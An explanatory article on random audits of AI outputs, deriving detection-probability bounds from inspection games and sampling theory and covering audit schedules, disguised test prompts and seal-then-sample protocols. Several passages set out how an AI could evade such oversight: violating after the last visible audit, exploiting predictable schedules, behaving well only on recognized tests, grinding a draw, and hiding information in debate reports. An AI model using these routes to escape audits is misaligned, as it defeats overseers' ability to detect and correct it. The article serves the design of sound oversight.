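# Detection guarantees from random audits of AI outputs

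## Why overseers audit a sample, and what they want guaranteed

A random audit checks a few items chosen at random instead of all of them. Tax offices examine a fraction of returns, customs officers open a fraction of containers, and ticket inspectors board a fraction of trains. An overseer of an AI system, usually the company that runs it, can likewise draw some of the system's outputs at random and give them to a reviewer. An *output* is the unit being sampled, such as one answer, one action by a software agent, or the whole transcript of a long task. A *violation* is an output that breaks one of the overseer's rules, deliberately or by accident. An *audit* is the review of one output, after the system has produced it, to decide whether it is a violation.

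### Too many outputs to read

In mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. It had about 700 million weekly users at the time. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry reported in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If each user still writes as much as in 2025, ChatGPT receives over four billion messages a day and answers nearly all of them. A reviewer who spends one minute on each answer can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing every answer would take about nine million people working every day of the year.

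One minute is also little time to review an agent's transcript that runs to hundreds of steps. Google's models process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens (words and pieces of words) every month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Some of those tokens are presumably input rather than output, but reading all of them at an ordinary speed would occupy roughly a billion people full-time.

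The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held workshops in 2025 with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts on how to monitor AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the barriers participants raised. One is that human review does not scale as fast as the systems do, and another is privacy, because the logs a reviewer would want to read contain things people told a chatbot in confidence. Even for harmless research on what people use ChatGPT for, OpenAI works from samples and uses software to analyze the messages. The growth figures in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) come from 0.1% of the users who joined in a certain period, and a classifier sorted their messages into 53 categories.

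Overseers can have all the outputs read by a *monitor*, an AI model that reads another model's outputs and flags suspicious ones. A monitor can read far more than any staff could, but somebody has to confirm its flags. If it flags nothing, there may have been nothing to flag, or it may have missed something. To find out which, someone with better judgment than the monitor has to look at outputs it passed. There are too many of those to read them all, so overseers still need to audit a sample.

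### Auditing, blocking and testing

An audit reviews an output after it has taken effect, so it can't prevent harm from that output as a block can. But a blocking filter has to judge every output while the user waits, so each judgment must be quick and inexpensive. If the filter misses a violation, the harm gets through, and if it raises a false alarm, it holds up someone who did nothing wrong. An audit allows more time for each output, because a reviewer with fifty transcripts to read instead of fifty million can look up the facts, rerun the code and ask a colleague. If the reviewer finds a violation, the overseer learns something about the system that produced it and can retrain it, restrict it or take it out of service before the next violation.

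Testing happens before release, on prompts that the testers invent. Rao and colleagues call such tests common and valuable, but list reasons why they fall short. A controlled setting cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and the same model may respond differently when given the same prompt again. There is also evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may act differently the rest of the time. A random audit avoids this last problem because the outputs come from real work and the overseer can draw the sample after the work is finished, so there need not be any special situation for the AI to detect. The AI can be told that audits take place, and even how many, but it must not be able to predict which outputs the overseer will draw.

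Overseers have reason to use all of these together, but random auditing is the only one in which the overseer supplies the randomness. When a developer says that a model passed 99% of its tests, the usefulness of that figure depends on how the testers chose their prompts and on whether the model behaves the same way elsewhere. But if an overseer draws one output in a hundred by a fair lottery, each output has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being drawn, whatever the AI does.

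### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied such situations since the 1960s as *inspection games*. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an *inspector* who verifies that another party, the *inspectee*, follows certain rules. The inspectee may gain by breaking them. The inspector has limited resources and can check only part of what the inspectee does, and the inspectee takes this into account when choosing when and where to violate the rules. This strategic choice separates the problem from ordinary quality control, such as sampling light bulbs in a factory, where defects are not deliberately placed to avoid inspection.

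To model such a situation as a game, the analyst gives each side a *payoff* for every possible outcome, which is a number for how good or bad that outcome is for that side. The inspector does worst when a violation goes undetected. The inspector's best outcome depends on the setting. An arms inspector would like there to be no violation at all, while a transport company that collects fines may earn more from a fare dodger it catches than from a passenger who pays. The inspectee gains from an undetected violation and loses from a detected one.

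The first applications were in arms control. In the early 1960s, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of how to verify treaties. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962), at the RAND Corporation, worked out what an inspector should do when allowed to examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons parts from an assembly line or tremors that could be earthquakes or secret nuclear tests. He was concerned at the outset that the other side might tamper with the population being sampled to make detection less likely.

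*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces what followed. Until about 1968 the work centred on a nuclear test ban and was mostly pure game theory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then introduced the accounting of nuclear material, which brought in measurement error and statistics. Later treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons raised harder questions about the politics of verification. By 2002, when Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the field in their handbook chapter *Inspection games*, the theory had spread to auditing and accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) recasts Dresher's problem as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Economists who study tax evasion independently developed much the same model.

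### A ticket inspector and a passenger

The smallest inspection game has two choices on each side, and Avenhaus's example of it is ticket control on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for riding without one is €60, and each check costs the transport company €1.50. (The amounts are invented; the structure is his.) The payoffs in euros are then:

| | Passenger buys a ticket | Passenger dodges the fare |
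|---|---|---|
| **Company checks** | company 1.50, passenger −3 | company 58.50, passenger −60 |
| **Company does not check** | company 3, passenger −3 | company 0, passenger 0 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the company checks every passenger, they all pay, and the checks waste money. If it then stops checking, passengers stop paying, which makes checks profitable again, and the cycle repeats.

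The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing its own while the other side's stays put. In this game both sides have to randomize. Let *p* be the *inspection probability*, the chance that the company checks a given passenger. A dodger pays nothing most of the time and €60 with probability *p*, so dodging costs 60*p* on average, against €3 for a ticket. If 60*p* is below 3, every calculating passenger dodges. If it is above 3, none of them does. The equilibrium sits where the two are equal:

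*p* = fare / fine = 3 / 60 = 5%

That formula depends on the fare and the fine, which are what the passenger stands to pay, and not on what a check costs the company. The cost of a check instead determines how often passengers dodge in equilibrium. The company is indifferent between checking and not checking when fines just cover the cost of checks, which happens when 1.50 / 60, or 2.5%, of passengers dodge. Each side's equilibrium behaviour must keep the other side indifferent, so the inspector cannot compute the right inspection rate without knowing the inspectee's payoffs.

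A wrong guess can be expensive. If a fine hurts some passengers only half as much as the company assumes, perhaps because they can often talk their way out of paying, then for them dodging and buying a ticket balance at a check rate of 3 / 30, or 10%. When the company still checks only 5%, dodging costs these passengers €1.50 on average and a ticket costs €3, so they dodge every time.

Changing the penalty can have odd effects for the same reason. *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) recounts George Tsebelis's well-known result that, in a simple inspection game, a harsher penalty lowers the equilibrium rate of inspection but does not change the rate of offending. Spengler and others have found variants in which this result fails, but the inspection rate in these games still depends on what the offender stands to gain and lose.

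In more elaborate games, the inspector needs to know less about the inspectee. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) considers an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer run of days, against an inspectee who may violate several times. The paper proves that the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or how much each one is worth. The strategy still depends on the size of the penalty relative to the gain from a successful violation. With two days and one inspection, the inspector should come on the first day with probability 1 / (2 + *k*), where *k* is that ratio. If an inspectee who is caught only loses the gain, *k* is 0 and the probability is 1/2. If the inspectee also loses an amount equal to that gain, *k* is 1 and the probability is 1/3.

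### An inspectee whose payoffs nobody knows

Many inspectors can easily learn the payoffs they need to know. A ticket inspector, for example, can look up the fare. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a US benefit program open only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can verify only a fraction of the claims. The agency sets the payments itself, so it knows what a false claimant would gain, and the paper's methods use payments and penalties of this kind to compute a near-optimal audit policy. Models of audits on AI *companies* can rely on similar knowledge. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which covers inspections to check whether an operator has made its model forget certain data, assumes that the auditor knows the relevant characteristics of the model and the share of data at issue, and points to legal powers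 that might let an auditor obtain this information.

When the inspectee is the AI system itself, it is much less clear where the numbers would come from. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets up an inspection game between a language model that answers questions and a second model that audits the answers. The equilibrium audit rate has the same form as the one for the trains. It is the answering model's gain from misbehaving, divided by the gap between its reward for good behaviour and its reward when an audit catches it misbehaving. The people who train the model choose the rewards, so they know the denominator. The numerator is an assumed value for whatever pull toward misbehaviour the model already has, for instance because earlier training favoured a plausible wrong answer over an admission of ignorance.

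Agarwal and colleagues use a controller that tests different reward schemes and keeps the ones that work, without trying to measure that pull. In their programming experiments, this cut the model's made-up answers by as much as 52%. The approach is sensible during training, when the overseer hands out the rewards and can watch the model adapt. The situation is different for an overseer who wants to know whether a deployed system is misbehaving.

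The table is hard to fill in for such a system. The overseer can retrain it or shut it down, but whether that works like a fine depends on what the system is aiming at, if anything, and that could change from one version to the next. Some violations will be plain mistakes that gain the system nothing, like that of a passenger who has left a monthly pass at home. Asking the system doesn't help much, since one that meant to break the rules would have reason to lie. The fare dodgers show that an inspection rate can fail badly when it is based on a wrong guess about the other side.

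The overseer needs to know less if it asks what happens if the AI violates, rather than whether it will, which depends on the AI's payoffs. The *detection probability* is the chance that a reviewer identifies at least one violation in the sample. It depends on two quantities, neither of which is a payoff. The first is the inspection probability *p*, which here means the chance that the overseer draws a given output, and the overseer sets it. The second is the *recognition probability*, *d*, which is the chance that the reviewer identifies a violation that has been drawn. It depends on how good the review is, and the overseer can at least try to measure it.

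The overseer wants a *strategy-independent bound*, a minimum detection probability that holds however the AI chooses when and where to commit violations. Such a bound would cover a cunning system, a careless one and one with no aims at all. It would not show that the AI will be deterred, because deterrence depends on what the AI stands to lose. The question is how high this bound can be when the overseer audits a random sample of the AI's outputs, and how far it falls when the sample is partly predictable, the violations are few or the reviewers overlook them.

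## The lower bound and its proof

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs in a week and the overseer audits 200 of them, chosen at random. If 100 of the 10,000 outputs are violations, the audit has about an 87% chance of including at least one. This probability does not depend on which 100 outputs are violations or why the AI produced them. The proof requires four premises and a short counting argument.

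### The premises

1. Every output has its final form before the draw, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
2. The draw is independent of everything the AI knew when it produced the outputs.
3. At least *k* of the outputs are violations.
4. A reviewer who draws a violation recognizes it as one.

Outputs must be in final form before the sample is drawn, because otherwise the audited party could fix the selected ones before they are checked. An overseer who keeps its own logs of the AI's outputs can usually prevent this. It is harder when the audited party also keeps the records, as in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). There, a client pays a provider to fine-tune a language model, or train it further on the client's data, and wants to know whether the provider carried out all the training steps. The provider first computes a hash of each step's record, a short fingerprint that would no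 longer match if anyone changed the record, and hands over the hashes. In the full protocol, the auditor then waits for the next number from a public source of randomness and uses it to choose which steps to recompute, so the provider learns which steps will be checked only when it is too late to repair a false record.

The proof relies mainly on the sample being independent of what the AI knows, which means that learning everything the AI knew would not change the odds of any possible sample. The AI can still know how many outputs there are, how many the overseer will audit, what the reviewers look for and what every earlier audit found. It can even know the exact procedure for the draw, provided that the procedure uses a random number the AI cannot see. An overseer could draw the sample on Monday instead of Friday without changing the mathematics, as long as the sample stayed secret until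 Friday. Drawing on Friday is safer because there is no sample to leak before then.

The bound gives the chance of detection if the AI has committed at least *k* violations. A violation here is an output that a reviewer would reject, so the number of violations can differ from the number of misdeeds. Xia and colleagues' auditor recomputes a chosen step by working forward from an earlier saved state, and rejects the step if anything along the way fails to match. One faked step can therefore make the auditor reject several later ones as well, and all of them count towards *k*. An overseer who samples whole transcripts, however, counts a transcript once, no matter how many rules the AI broke in it.

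Perfect recognition is an idealization, since real reviewers miss some violations, which lowers the detection probability. The assumption simplifies the problem because every violation drawn is also detected. The detection probability is then the probability that a random sample contains at least one of the *k* violations.

### A fixed number of audits

Suppose an overseer draws two of five outputs, A to E, at random, and D and E are violations. Three of the ten possible pairs (AB, AC and BC) contain no violation. All pairs are equally likely, so the overseer misses both violations with probability 3/10 and detects at least one with probability 7/10. If the violations were A and C instead, three pairs (BD, BE and DE) would still contain no violation.

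The general case works the same way. Write C(*N*, *m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* items out of *N*. The overseer can draw C(*N*, *m*) different samples, all equally likely. A sample misses every violation when all its members come from the *N* − *k* clean outputs, and there are C(*N* − *k*, *m*) samples like that. With exactly *k* violations, then,

detection probability = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)

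With more than *k* violations, the probability of detection is higher, because an extra violation can only turn a miss into a hit. The formula includes the number of violations but not their locations.

Statisticians know this as the hypergeometric formula, and inspectors have used it for a long time. Xia and colleagues apply it to a run of 200 training steps with 10 random checks. The chance of detection is 5.00% if one step would fail a check, 22.83% if five would and 40.85% if ten would. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, applies it to nuclear material at Los Alamos, where staff measure a random selection of the items in the inventory. Written out in factorials, as Wendelberger has it, the chance of a miss is

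(*N* − *k*)! (*N* − *m*)! / (*N*! (*N* − *k* − *m*)!)

Swapping *k* and *m* does not change this expression. The chance of a miss is therefore the same whether the *k* violations are fixed and the *m* audits are placed at random, or the audits are fixed and the violations are placed at random.

Let the violations fall, one at a time. The first lands on an unaudited output with probability (*N* − *m*) / *N*. If it does, there are *N* − 1 places left, of which *N* − *m* − 1 are unaudited, so the next one escapes with probability (*N* − *m* − 1) / (*N* − 1). Continuing through all *k* of them gives

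miss probability = (*N* − *m*)/*N* × (*N* − *m* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *m* − *k* + 1)/(*N* − *k* + 1)

For small *k* this is easy to do by hand. In the strictest of Wendelberger's categories, inspectors need a 95% chance of finding a defect if 3% of the items are defective. For 100 items, three of them defective, the required sample in his tables is 63 measurements. The probability of missing all three defects is 37/100 × 36/99 × 35/98, or 4.8%. With 62 measurements it would be 5.2%, just above the 5% limit.

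Taking one away from both the top and the bottom of a fraction smaller than 1 makes the fraction smaller. So every factor in the product is at most as large as the leading one, (*N* − *m*)/*N*, which equals 1 − *m*/*N*. There are *k* factors, so the whole product is at most (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ, and

detection probability ≥ 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ

This is the lower bound in the form that is easiest to use. The ratio *m*/*N* is the inspection probability *p*.

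A second lower bound comes from holding the violations fixed and following the audits one at a time. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues take this approach in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, where a client has stored a file on an untrusted server and asks for proof that randomly chosen blocks are still there. In the notation used here, they find that the detection probability is at least 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ᵐ and at most 1 − (1 − *k*/(*N* − *m* + 1))ᵐ. If the server has corrupted 1% of a 10,000-block file, 460 random checks detect the corruption with a probability above 99%. Both lower bounds are valid, but the one with *m*/*N* is closer to the true probability when there are more audits than violations, which is the situation an overseer has most reason to worry about.

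### Ten thousand outputs and 200 audits

For the week described at the start, with *N* = 10,000 and *m* = 200, the inspection probability is 2%.

| Violations (*k*) | Average number in the sample | Exact detection probability | Lower bound, 1 − 0.98ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18.30% | 18.29% |
| 100 | 2 | 86.87% | 86.74% |

The lower bound is so close to the exact detection probability that an overseer can use it instead of computing factorials. For 100 violations, Ateniese and colleagues' two formulas give a range of 86.6% to 87.1% for the exact probability.

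The average in the bottom row can make detection seem more certain than it is. With 100 violations, the sample contains two on average, but about 13% of samples contain none, and others offset them by containing three or more. Detection becomes more likely than not only once there are 35 violations. An audit of this size would probably expose habitual violations, but it would miss a single violation 49 times out of 50.

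### Why randomizing does not help the AI

In the ticket game, both sides had to randomize, because either could exploit a predictable opponent. Could an AI lower its chance of detection by also choosing at random where to violate?

An AI could not lower its chance of detection below the bound by randomizing which outputs are violations. Let *V* be the set of outputs that end up as violations. For any particular *V* with *k* members, the formula above gives the detection probability, and larger sets have higher detection probabilities. If the AI chooses *V* at random, its overall chance of detection is the average of the probabilities for the separate sets, weighted by how often it picks each. If every set has at least *k* members, every probability in that average is at least the bound, so the average is too.

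This averaging depends on the independence premise. The proof multiplies the probability that the AI picks a certain *V* by the probability that the sample misses it, which is correct only if the odds of the draw are the same whichever *V* the AI picked. If the AI had some hint of the sample, it could pick sets that the sample was likely to miss, and the averaging argument would no longer hold.

The same argument covers deterministic strategies. The AI may violate only when the user seems careless, or only on tasks where it expects to gain a lot. It may violate by mistake whenever a question mentions Portuguese tax law. Each of these produces some *V*, and the sample is as likely to hit that *V* as any other of the same size. The AI can lower its risk of detection by violating less, which makes *V* smaller and lowers the bound.

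### A coin for each output

A lottery over a batch needs a finished batch. An agent that works around the clock may never produce one, or the overseer may not want to wait for it. The overseer can instead toss a biased coin after each output, which comes up "audit" with probability *p*. Each violation then escapes with probability 1 − *p*. The coins are independent of each other, so *k* violations all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and

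detection probability ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

This is the lower bound for the fixed sample again, with *p* in place of *m*/*N*. The fixed sample does slightly better than the coins because it always includes exactly *m* audits. If one violation escapes, all *m* audits fall on the remaining outputs, so the next violation is slightly more likely to be audited. With independent coin flips, that probability stays at *p*. The difference is noticeable only when the batch is small. In Xia and colleagues' example of 10 checks on 200 steps, the probability of detection with ten bad steps is 40.85%, while coins with *p* = 5% would give 40.13%.

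Flipping a coin for each output also makes the reviewers' workload uneven. At an audit rate of 2%, a batch of 10,000 outputs leads to 200 audits on average, but the number will often be about 14 higher or lower, so the overseer needs some spare capacity.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a coin of this kind that outsiders can check. It proposes a network in which strangers' computers run AI models for paying users, and some of those computers might cheat, for example by running a cheaper model than the user paid for. Each job specifies in advance which future value from a public source of randomness will decide whether it is audited. That value is published only after the deadline for logging the job's receipt. A hash function then combines the receipt and the value into an effectively random number between 0 and 1, and the job goes to an auditor if this number is below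 the published audit rate. The result cannot be known while the job is running. Anyone can recompute it afterwards, so the network's operator cannot skip audits unnoticed or aim them at particular workers.

### An AI that watches the audits

The proof already accounts for everything the AI learns from its users and its work, as one more influence on *V*. What the AI learns from the audits themselves needs separate treatment, because if the overseer reviews outputs as they come, the AI may find out which of its earlier outputs were reviewed and adapt.

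With a fixed number of audits, this can let the AI violate with no chance of detection. The inspectee in von Stengel's game can count the inspector's visits and violate freely after the last one. Suppose an AI has 100 tasks ahead of it, and the overseer has picked five of them at random to audit, each audit visible to the AI as soon as the task is done. The AI can behave perfectly until the fifth audit and then violate in every remaining task, about 16 on average, without being detected. Von Stengel shows that when getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector should make all choices of days equally likely, and the inspectee is then indifferent about when to violate. In the example, an AI that violates from the start also averages about 16 violations before the first audit, because that stretch is on average as long as the one after the last audit, but the first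 audit is then certain to catch it. An overseer who wants a minimum detection probability from a fixed sample must therefore keep the AI from learning anything about the draw until the batch is complete, most simply by not drawing until then.

A coin never runs out. Suppose the overseer tosses a fresh one after each output, and the AI sees the result before it starts on the next. Consider the moment when the AI has just completed a violation, all its earlier ones having escaped. It may have chosen this moment with great care, in the light of every toss so far. But the coin for this output is still in the air, and it comes up "no audit" with probability 1 − *p* whatever came before. To commit *k* violations undetected, the AI has to get through *k* such moments, and the chance shrinks by the factor 1 − *p* each time. So

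probability that the AI commits *k* violations and the overseer draws none of them ≤ (1 − *p*)ᵏ

It is "at most" rather than "equal to" because the AI may stop before it reaches *k*.

A player who sits out some spins of a fair roulette wheel, and bets only when the previous spins look promising, faces the same odds as one who bets every time. Probability theorists call this *optional skipping*. Simons, Yang and Yao (2002), building partly on theorems of J. L. Doob, give general conditions under which a sequence of independent, identically distributed random variables remains independent and identically distributed after some of them are skipped. Here the AI skips the coin tosses for its non-violating outputs. The tosses for its violations are still independent, with the same *p*, because the AI had to decide whether each output would be a violation before the toss for that output.

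The adaptive bound applies to the probability that the AI commits *k* violations and none is detected. The probability of escaping detection given that the AI committed *k* violations can be much higher. Suppose *p* is 5% and an AI plans a hundred violations but stops as soon as an audit catches one. It reaches the hundredth only if the first 99 all escape detection, which happens in 0.6% of cases, and it then has a 5% chance of being caught on the last one. Among cases with a full hundred violations, audits therefore catch the AI only 5% of the time, even though 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is 99.4%. Nearly all attempts end before the hundredth violation because an audit catches an earlier one.

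The adaptive bound also limits how many violations the AI can expect to get away with before the overseer draws one. At least *j* violations escape first only if the first *j* coins all come up "no audit", which has a probability of at most (1 − *p*)ʲ. The average of a whole number that cannot be negative is the sum of its chances of reaching 1, 2, 3 and so on. This gives

average number of violations before the first one drawn ≤ (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)³ + … = (1 − *p*) / *p*

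The maximum expected number of undetected violations is 19 for an inspection probability of 5% and 49 for 2%. An AI that keeps committing violations until it is caught reaches these averages. The maximum doesn't depend on the number of outputs, so even an AI with a million outputs can expect no more than 19 undetected violations at 5%.

The number of violations before detection varies widely around the average. At a 5% audit rate, an AI that violates at every opportunity has about an even chance of committing 13 or fewer undetected violations before it is caught, and about one chance in twenty of committing 59 or more. The count also depends on reviewers reading a drawn output at once. If they take a day, any violations during that day add to the count.

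### The same step in proofs about debate

Researchers who study *AI debate* have used similar reasoning. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who could not answer it alone. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater who claims that a long randomized computation will usually end in "yes". At each step, the debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1. An opponent, the cross-examiner, can halt the debate at any point and challenge either the latest report or a drift over several recent ones. The judge then checks the challenged steps by drawing fresh samples of them.

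One of their lemmas states that a debater who reports honestly, and whose claim is true, wins with a probability of at least 3/5 against every strategy open to the cross-examiner. The cross-examiner can watch the whole debate and pick its moment, just as an AI can pick its moment to violate. But the judge's samples are independent of everything that came before. As long as the honest debater's own estimates are reasonably accurate, which they almost always are, the chance that a challenge wrongly defeats it is at most two in a trillion at any given moment. By picking the moment, the cross-examiner only picks which of these tiny chances applies. (The bound is as low as 3/5 because the computation itself has to come out right only two times in three.)

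The lemma uses the same independence step as the audit proof, but it protects an honest party from a false conviction rather than guaranteeing detection. Holland and colleagues prove much less about dishonest debaters. With their added drift check, a debater who shifts every report by a constant amount above a certain size wins with a probability below 1/150. Their main finding is negative: a debater can bias its reports by amounts too small to affect its chance of winning, and over many steps these biases can convey a good deal of information unrelated to the question under debate.

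*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) comes closer to a detection bound. A debater who defends a wrong answer has to split the question into smaller ones and answer those too. If the debater passes the protocol's checks, at least one of the smaller answers must be wrong. The opponent picks one by lottery, and the debate continues on that one, repeating this for *L* levels. Whatever has happened so far, the error stays in play at each level with a probability of at least 1/ρ, where ρ is a parameter of the protocol. As with the coins, a bound that holds after every possible history can be multiplied step by step, so the wrong debater loses with a probability of at least (1/ρ)ᴸ, however it plays. Here the multiplication weakens the guarantee, because the debate follows a single thread and has to stay with the error at every level, whereas in random audits each further violation gives the overseer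 another chance. If ρ were 2 and there were five levels, the guarantee would be only about 3%.

### No other draw guarantees more

Against a single violation, no method of choosing *m* outputs has a better detection guarantee than a uniform lottery, in which every output has the same chance of being chosen.

Any method gives the *N* outputs inspection probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_N, which add up to the average number of audits, *m*. These probabilities cannot all be larger than *m*/*N*, so at least one output has an inspection probability of *m*/*N* or less. If that output is the AI's only violation, the overseer detects it with a probability of at most *m*/*N*. The uniform lottery inspects every output with probability *m*/*N*, so no method has a better worst case.

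For example, an overseer with 200 audits might always review the first 100 outputs of the week and draw the other 100 at random from the remaining 9,900. A violation among the first 100 is then certain to be caught, but a violation anywhere else has about a 1% chance of being drawn, half of what it would have under the uniform lottery. This matters even if the AI does not know about the arrangement, because a strategy-independent bound has to cover an AI whose violation falls among the later outputs by chance.

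A similar argument works for any number *k* of violations. Whichever *m* outputs the overseer audits, the share of all possible sets of *k* outputs that avoid the sample is C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*). This equals C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*), the miss probability of the uniform lottery. Every method of choosing *m* outputs therefore has the same miss probability when averaged over all possible sets of *k* violations. If a method does better than the uniform lottery against some sets, it must do worse against others.

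In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove a related result about a different task. Their auditor wants to estimate whether a web platform's model makes favourable decisions equally often for two groups of people. The platform may replace the model after the audit, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. If the platform's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing the questions beats random sampling, even if the auditor chooses each one based on earlier answers. With models this flexible, the answer about one case gives the auditor no information about the others, so earlier answers can't help in choosing the next question.

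Overseers of AI systems often know something about where to look. Some outputs could do far more harm than others, and a monitor may have flagged a few as suspicious. An overseer may reasonably accept a weaker worst-case guarantee for a better chance of detecting problems in those outputs.

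## Unpredictability, and what a leak costs

The proof of the lower bound requires the draw to be independent of all the information the AI had when it produced its outputs. An overseer can break that independence without noticing, for instance by reviewing at regular hours or by letting the AI see which of its earlier outputs a reviewer has opened. How much this lowers the chance of detection depends on what information leaks and how many violations the AI commits. The same leak can make a single violation twenty times harder to catch but barely change the chance of catching at least one of a hundred.

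### What the AI must not know

A draw is *unpredictable* if the chance that the overseer will draw an output is still *p* given everything the AI knows when it acts. This includes the user's request, the time of day, its memory of earlier tasks and any hints about the review process. A *leak* is anything the AI observes before acting that changes that chance.

The condition applies to each output separately, so an average audit rate can hide outputs that fail it. Suppose reviewers draw only from outputs produced between nine and five, which make up a third of the total. If they read 15% of those, the overall audit rate is 5%, but an AI that knows the time also knows that an output has a 15% chance of being audited during those hours and no chance outside them. Outputs from a product that the company never logs also have no chance of being audited. A bound that holds whatever strategy the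 AI uses can rely only on the lowest of these chances, which here is zero.

Keeping an audit schedule secret does not make it random. Suppose the overseer secretly reads every 20th output, starting with number 7. It reads 5% of the outputs, but it is certain to miss a violation at number 8 and to catch one at number 27. This works about as well as random selection if the AI's violations are scattered at random, but they may follow a pattern. An agent that repeats the same 20-step job and always goes wrong at step 8 would never be caught. An AI that finds out about two or three of the audits can also work out the rest of the schedule.

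The overseer could improve on this by choosing the starting number, from 1 to 20, at random. Every output then has a 5% chance of being audited, so the guarantee holds for a single violation, but it still fails for several. The agent that always goes wrong at step 8 escapes with a probability of 95%, however often it repeats the job, because a starting number that misses one of its violations misses them all. To cover several violations, the definition must also require that the chance of auditing each one is at least *p* even given that the earlier ones escaped. Making a separate random choice for each output meets this condition, and so does drawing a random sample from a finished batch.

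### Tests that a model can recognize

Overseers can also mix their own test prompts in with real ones, but the tests must then look exactly like real use. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses this kind of disguise to check whether a company runs the language model it advertises. The auditor sends random queries, behaves like any other customer, and reveals itself only after receiving the answer and a commitment (a kind of hash) to the calculations behind it.

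If test prompts are perfectly disguised, the provider faces the same chance of an audit on every query. A poor disguise quickly lowers that chance on prompts that look real. Suppose that 5% of prompts are tests and that the AI spots nine out of ten of them. Only about 0.5% of the prompts that look real to it are then tests. If the AI behaves well whenever it spots a test, its chance of being inspected when it misbehaves is about a tenth of what the overseer intended.

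Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives limits on what tests can reveal about a model that misbehaves only on inputs with a certain feature, when that feature is rare in tests but common in use. The misbehavior need not be intentional. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

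If one test prompt in a thousand has the feature, testers who choose prompts at random need 1,000 on average to find one that has it, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Until then, a safe model and an unsafe one give identical results. Suppose the testers use only 100 prompts, half of all real inputs have the feature, and the unsafe model does the maximum harm on those inputs and none on the rest. Srivastava's bound then implies that any formula they use to estimate the rate of harm in real use will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

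Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help testers in the worst case. Srivastava constructs models for which *m* prompts, however chosen, hit a feature of frequency ε with probability at most *m*ε. In a cryptographic version, every real input contains a kind of password that testers have no feasible way to find, so the model passes every test but misbehaves on every real input.

These are worst cases built for a proof, not measurements of existing models, but they show how auditing real outputs differs from testing. Every real output from the model with the password is a violation, so an overseer who audits just one only has to recognize it. In the milder cases, detection depends on how often the feature appears in real use. If 10% of real inputs have the feature, 30 random audits have a 96% chance of including at least one of them, even if the feature never came up in any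 test.

### Record, seal, draw

An overseer can make a draw unpredictable by waiting until the outputs are final to make it. In the full protocol of Xia and colleagues for outsourced training, the provider keeps the training records but hands over hashes of them before a public source of randomness decides which steps the auditor will recompute. The protocol also keeps either side from steering the draw. Before training starts, the client and the provider agree on how many steps the auditor will check, the rule for choosing them, and which public source to use. The provider links each hash to the one before and, at the end, submits a *seal*, a short summary of all the hashes. The auditor acknowledges the seal and must then use the first number the source publishes after the acknowledgment. This number and the seal together determine which steps the auditor checks.

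The public source is drand, a service in which several operators jointly produce random numbers. Nobody can learn a number early unless enough operators conspire. The auditor cannot choose the number, so the provider has no reason to suspect that the auditor picked the steps to suit itself.

Xia and colleagues tried the sequence on a model with seven billion parameters. They falsified three of 100 training steps and had an auditor check ten, selected by a rule that combines chance with signs of suspicion. The auditor accepted seven steps and then rejected step 35, where the recorded update had size zero and the recomputed one about 0.085. In this test, a local computer generated the random numbers after the seal, rather than drand. In a smaller run with 20 steps, drand supplied the number, and the three steps drawn included the one fabricated step. These two tests show that the procedure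 can be carried out, but they do not establish a detection rate.

All this fails if the provider can prepare many seals and submit whichever turns out best. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies the same order to single answers from a language model, therefore requires an outside service to record exactly one accepted set of commitments per session before any random number is available. Without the service, the draw could be computed from the record itself using a hash function, which cryptographers often use as a source of apparent randomness. Anyone could then recompute the draw, including the party under audit, which could keep altering the record before submitting it until the draw missed every violation. This is known as *grinding*. Letting that party choose which past number from the public source to use has the same effect.

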